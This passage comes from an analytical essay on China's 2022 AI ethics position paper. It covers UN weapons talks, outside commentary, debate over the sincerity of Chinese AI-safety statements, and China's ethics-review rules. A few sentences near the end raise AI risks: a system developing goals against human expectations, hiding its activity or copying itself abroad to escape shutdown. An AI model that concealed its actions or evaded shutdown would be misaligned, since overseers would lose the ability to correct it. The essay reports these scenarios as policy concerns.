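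It is less clear how far Xi shares the researchers' fears. He defined neither phrase, and they appear in different parts of the speech. Arcesati saw one hint in his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks", which could mean that he worries about flaws in the models' design. But she also pointed to an essay that the party's main theory journal had published the day before. The essay treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. On that view, people could gradually lose control by leaving too many decisions to machines that work as intended.

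Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered a more political explanation in the same collection. Officials thought it was enough to regulate applications while Chinese models lagged behind, but now that the models are approaching the frontier, China needs to show foreign governments and customers that it takes their concerns seriously. Officials may also be sincerely worried, since more capable models give them more reason to be. Rules would be better evidence of this than speeches, and Lu noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Schaefer expected China to soon require more testing before models are released.

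### Two lists of papers

The Action Plan and Xi's speech do not cover weapons, which China addressed in separate submissions to the UN. Those submissions also show what has become of the 2022 paper.

In April 2025 China answered a General Assembly request for views on military AI. Its submission, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), mentions China's 2021 paper and 2023 Initiative but not its 2022 paper. Much of the substance comes from the 2021 paper, including the demands that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that a human always bear final responsibility. The proposal for testing systems by risk level is almost word for word from the Initiative. China also put forward a new slogan, "a people-centered approach in military applications of AI", and offered to discuss it with other countries.

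Seven months later, in November, the Chinese government (2025) cited the 2021 and 2022 papers to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) but left out the 2023 Initiative. It did mention a "Global Governance Initiative", but that is a separate programme, which Xi proposed in September 2025 and which is not specifically about AI.

The difference is probably due to the audience. At the CCW, China was describing its record in that forum, where it had submitted both position papers. The General Assembly had asked about military AI, and on that subject the 2021 paper makes most of the same points as the 2022 paper, more firmly. Two documents are limited evidence, but they suggest that China now uses the 2022 paper mainly to show that it has taken part in the Geneva talks.

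China's list for the CCW parties also omits its 2022 working paper on LAWS, the one text in which it proposed a ban. China introduced the list with "such as", so it was not meant to be complete. Even so, in the November 2025 paper China did not demand human control of weapons or propose the content of a rule on LAWS. It praised the CCW as the most appropriate forum for the subject and asked for "substantive progress as soon as possible".

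### The Seventh Review Conference

The next chance for progress was the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to agree on binding rules that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed the idea. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty.

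The conference lost time on its first day because Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold says delegates then weakened the text in stages. By Friday afternoon the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone seemed to understand. Overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still provided for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone.

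The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement". She conceded that the outcome could be viewed positively or negatively. Campaigners called the agreement a "watered-down mandate".

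Both accounts blame Russia and the United States, and neither mentions China. Since any party could have blocked the decision, China at least accepted it. The outcome suits China in some ways, because it keeps the talks in the forum China prefers and preserves China's veto over the result. But the words Russia had removed would have covered the ban on "unacceptable" weapons that China proposed in 2022. Delegates can still write that ban, narrow as it is, into the instrument, but their new mandate does not require them to.

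## How people outside the Chinese government read the paper

Few people outside the Chinese government have written about the 2022 paper. The direct commentary consists of a lecture slide, a short post by an American institute, an item on a legal news site, a database entry and a passage in a doctoral dissertation. Many more people have debated whether China means what it says about controlling AI, which bears on the paper even though they rarely mention it.

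### Familiar content for a new audience

One of the earliest readings is in *Ethical A.I. in China*, the slides for a lecture Pingjing Yang gave in Vienna in December 2022. Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, was then a junior fellow at the city's Institute for Human Sciences. Yang wrote that the Ethical Norms of 2021 and the Opinion of March 2022 already covered most of the paper's content, and that the paper focused more on international collaboration within the UN.

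The shared wording confirms the first claim. The second is only partly right, because the rule on joint research also came from the Opinion and the paper's section on cooperation does not mention the UN. The connection to the UN comes from the meeting where China submitted the paper. China did add the call for an international agreement on AI ethics and the attack on "exclusive groups" for foreign readers.

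The paper China took to Geneva repackages its domestic policy but leaves out the penalties and the user's right to learn that a product contains AI and to opt out. These omissions matter more than the repackaging, because a government's advice to others is more believable if it has already asked the same of its own companies.

Du's dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Lyceum of the Philippines University, 2025), is one of the few academic works to name the paper. Du cites it in arguing that Chinese AI ethics puts collective well-being above individual autonomy. The paper's opening, which refers to the well-being of all humankind, fits that reading. The demands under the four headings fit it less well, because several of them, such as the right to withdraw personal data and compensation for people harmed by AI, protect individuals. The missing opt-out would be better evidence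 for Du. However, the paper is weak evidence of China's priorities at home, because diplomats wrote it for foreign governments.

### Distrust, and a reply from inside the system

The most hostile reading is *It is difficult to trust China on ethical AI governance*, from the Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank. The institute objects that the Chinese government censors the internet, controls what schools teach, and may be using AI and data to build a totalitarian state. It concludes that nobody should trust the Communist Party's vision of AI ethics, because China does not meet the standards of the "Social Contract for the AI Age", a framework the institute promotes.

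The post discusses none of the paper's demands. Its description of the paper repeats a China Daily article by Zeng Yi almost word for word, and its only link is to that article. Kaushik (2022), in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, had already raised the objection, finding it "mystifying" that a country notorious for violating AI ethics should publish the Ethical Norms.

China's record of censorship and surveillance is a good reason to doubt that its government would apply the paper's principles to itself, but it doesn't affect whether the proposals are sound. Testing an AI product before use, for example, is sensible advice that other governments could follow without trusting China's.

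The institute could have made a stronger case from the text. Since the paper defers to national laws and principles, a government that had legalised mass surveillance could say it was complying. Because the paper leaves so much to each country's judgement, China's own judgement matters more than it would in a treaty with precise rules.

Zeng had made the case for the paper a week after China submitted it. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences but has also sat on the government's AI governance committee, and so is not an outside observer. According to Yang, those at the committee's first meeting in 2019 included Zeng, other academics, technology executives and an official from the science ministry. This mixture is typical. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) traces the Chinese approach to a fairly stable group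 from government, universities and companies, which government actors cultivate and lead. An independent Chinese assessment of the position paper would therefore be hard to find.

Zeng's main argument is that the paper's values, including human dignity, fairness, privacy and transparency, are a matter of international consensus rather than peculiar to China. Zeng wrote that they are consistent with the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. But Zeng also argued that each country must choose its own mix of principles, standards and laws, because countries differ in history, political system and stage of development. China's mix, as Zeng listed it, includes laws on personal information and data security, rules for recommendation algorithms, and a court ruling on how judges should handle facial recognition cases. This list is the strongest part of Zeng's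 defence, because Chinese companies must obey those laws whatever happens to the position paper.

The comparison with UNESCO helps China less than Zeng suggested. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which China joined in adopting, rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and states that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility. The 2022 paper includes neither point. It does not contradict the recommendation, but it omits the commitment that would have answered the Dukakis Institute's criticism.

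### Confusion and neglect

Other readers misclassified the paper or overlooked it. China Justice Observer, a legal news site, gave it a headline that fits the 2021 paper, but the site's four-point summary covers human rights, accountability, data quality and unlawful uses of AI. The editors had evidently looked at the text, so they probably got the headline wrong because of the paper's connection to the weapons convention. The paper's entry in the AGORA database has a machine-generated summary that no editor has reviewed yet.

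A more important omission is in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Sheehan traces the phrase "always under human control" from the 2021 Ethical Norms to the 2023 Initiative, skipping the 2022 position paper. In his account, the Norms were the first hint that concern about advanced AI was entering Chinese policy, but they were soft law from a single ministry. ChatGPT then brought AI safety to wide attention in China, and the Initiative made the phrase a principle backed by the party's leaders.

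The 2022 paper falls between those two texts. It shows that the Foreign Ministry was using the idea abroad eleven months before Xi announced the Initiative, so the phrase had already spread beyond the science ministry. Xi's endorsement gave the idea more authority, but the 2022 paper makes the Initiative weaker evidence of new concern. China's diplomats were calling for human control two weeks before ChatGPT came out, and the Initiative may simply have reused existing wording.

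Sheehan also explains why English translations can mislead. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It can mean preventing an AI catastrophe, protecting a model from hackers, or keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. For years, party leaders called for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and the context suggested to Sheehan that they mainly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. Li Song used nearly the same formula when he submitted the 2022 paper, saying, according to Xinhua, that AI should be "safe, reliable, controllable".

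Most English readers would take this as a promise that AI systems will not malfunction or harm people. A Chinese official might also take it to mean that foreigners cannot cut off the technology and that chatbots will not spread forbidden opinions. Yang's slides, which compare 22 Chinese policy documents with 44 from the European Union and 45 from the United States, suggest that such language is common in China. "Controllability" tied with security and privacy as the most frequent label for the Chinese texts, but was not in the top three for the EU or US texts.

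The paper is also missing from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that collects Chinese statements since 2017 that suggest a willingness to cooperate. MIRI is an American organisation that warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The 2022 paper may have seemed too mild to include, because it has no striking warning about extreme risks.

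One of the statements that MIRI did include contains a point missing from the paper. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". China's diplomats had evidently not abandoned the idea, although the Initiative also omitted it three months later.

### Concern or positioning

MIRI's memo argues one side of a wider dispute over whether such statements express real concern about AI or only serve China's diplomacy. Besides Xi's 2026 speech and Zhang's remark, it quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition". It also cites Xi's public agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The nuclear agreement is the most persuasive of these examples because it concerns a specific decision that China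 could be seen to break, whereas China gave up nothing by making the other statements.

Stronger language followed in November 2026 in an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, which jacquesthibs (2026) describes in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing AI down.

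On the other side, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, examined the China AI Safety and Development Association. China launched this network of universities and laboratories in February 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Yet it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The lack of a Chinese website suggests that the association was built to talk to foreigners, which the commentary also describes as its main purpose.

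Other Chinese efforts had more substance, according to the same commentary. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had tested models for dangerous abilities with methods close to those of British and American researchers. But none of the Chinese companies that signed earlier international commitments at a summit in Seoul had fulfilled them. The commentary concluded that China's government still ranked the safety of advanced AI below development and growth.

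The two sides had a new case to argue over in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced AI and tighter export controls on China. China's foreign ministry called this "fearmongering". Less than two weeks later, Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*), but neither government agreed to slow AI development.

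The ministry's response can be explained without assuming that human control was only a slogan. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that Chinese officials and state media mostly attacked what Amodei had written about China and said little about a slowdown itself. Outside official statements, they found more scepticism than rejection. Many people doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, while some influential people in Chinese AI policy privately told them of growing concern and an interest in slowing down. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a column in Singapore's Straits Times, argued that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international standards. That aim is compatible with concern about AI.

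Chinese officials may also have a different idea of what keeping control of AI requires. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Officials with that much confidence in the state's power can demand human control and see no need to slow down. Their confidence may be misplaced if a system hides what it is doing or copies itself abroad. Not all officials seem to share this confidence, since The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe.

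Most of this evidence is from 2023 or later, so it is a poor guide to what China meant in the 2022 paper. Sheehan judged that concern about extreme risks was still marginal in Chinese policy debates before ChatGPT. The paper does not describe an AI system that resists its developers. When China asked in 2022 for AI to stay under human control, it probably meant the ordinary reliability and oversight that the Ethical Norms already required, and may well have been sincere.

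### The ethics-review rules

Binding rules are a better test of the charge that China does not mean what it says, because companies have to spend money to comply with them. China has issued two sets of rules on ethics review, which is one of the paper's main demands. Both cite the March 2022 Opinion as a basis, and neither cites the position paper. The rules are therefore evidence that China was serious about the policy behind the paper, but the paper did not cause them.

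CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is a translation of the 2023 rules, which apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. Organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research need a review committee that includes outsiders and experts in fields such as ethics and law. Two thirds of the members present must vote for a project to approve it. The committee must normally decide within 30 days. It must check on approved projects at least once a year, and suspend or end them if necessary. It must register with a national platform and report on its work every year.

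The additional expert review covers three kinds of AI project:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models that can mobilise or steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

The 2023 rules may not apply to military laboratories. They do not mention weapons, and they leave matters of national security to other laws, although one of the ten bodies behind them is the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

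The second set of rules applies only to AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026) dates the rules' adoption to 20 March 2026, and the industry ministry announced them on 3 April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "guideline", though many of them impose duties. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes a full unofficial translation. Its commentary says that every organisation developing AI must set up a committee, but the relevant article refers back to the 2023 rules, so the duty seems to cover only those working in sensitive areas. Organisations without a suitable committee can send their projects to an outside "service centre". A Chinese-language explainer in China Electronics News presents the help for small firms as a way to cut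 their compliance costs.

Set beside the 2022 paper, the rules are much more specific:

| Demand in the 2022 paper | 2023 rules | 2026 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics review | A committee of at least seven must approve the project | The same, or review by a service centre |
| Human control | Algorithms and systems must be "controllable" | Reviewers ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in the system |
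| Joint research | The project must pass the reviews that each partner's country requires | No new rule, so the 2023 one applies |
| Avoiding bias | Systems must be fair and just | Reviewers ask how developers chose the training data and what they did to prevent discrimination |
| Accountability | Violators face penalties and may be liable for damage | Developers keep logs; penalties come from other laws |

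Under the 2026 rules, an inspector could learn more about the hiring tool that ranks warehouse applicants. If the rules covered the project, its file would have to describe the algorithm, the data source and the ethical risks. Reviewers would have to ask whether the recruiter can intervene in the ranking, which is a clearer question than whether the program is under human control. They would still have no figure for the largest acceptable gap between men and women. Because the tool poses no obvious risk to safety or health, the software company's own committee could probably approve it without outside experts.

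That committee is the system's weak point because its members judge projects that their own organisation wants to finish. An applicant who objects to a decision appeals to the same committee. The 2023 rules let anyone report a violation to the authorities, and they forbid starting a project without approval, forging documents and going beyond what the committee approved. But neither set of rules specifies a fine, and both refer to other laws, which for AI include those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

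Public evidence of enforcement is thin. The government should be able to see on the national platform how many committees exist and which high-risk projects they have approved, but this information doesn't show outsiders how often committees have refused projects or whether anyone has been penalized. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the industry ministry began a pilot in May 2026 to explore how to carry out AI ethics reviews in practice, starting in provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones. By then, the first rules had been in effect for more than two years.

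The rules also cover both meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security". According to CSET's introduction to a draft of the 2026 measures, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, committees must confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the "Communist Party-led social order". Expert reviews are required both for models that could sway public opinion and for autonomous systems that could injure people. A committee could enforce the safety requirements more strictly than the political ones, or the reverse.

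The rules also do not address the Dukakis Institute's complaint about surveillance. They mainly govern AI research and development, and they name universities, institutes, hospitals and companies, not police forces that buy finished face-recognition systems to track people.
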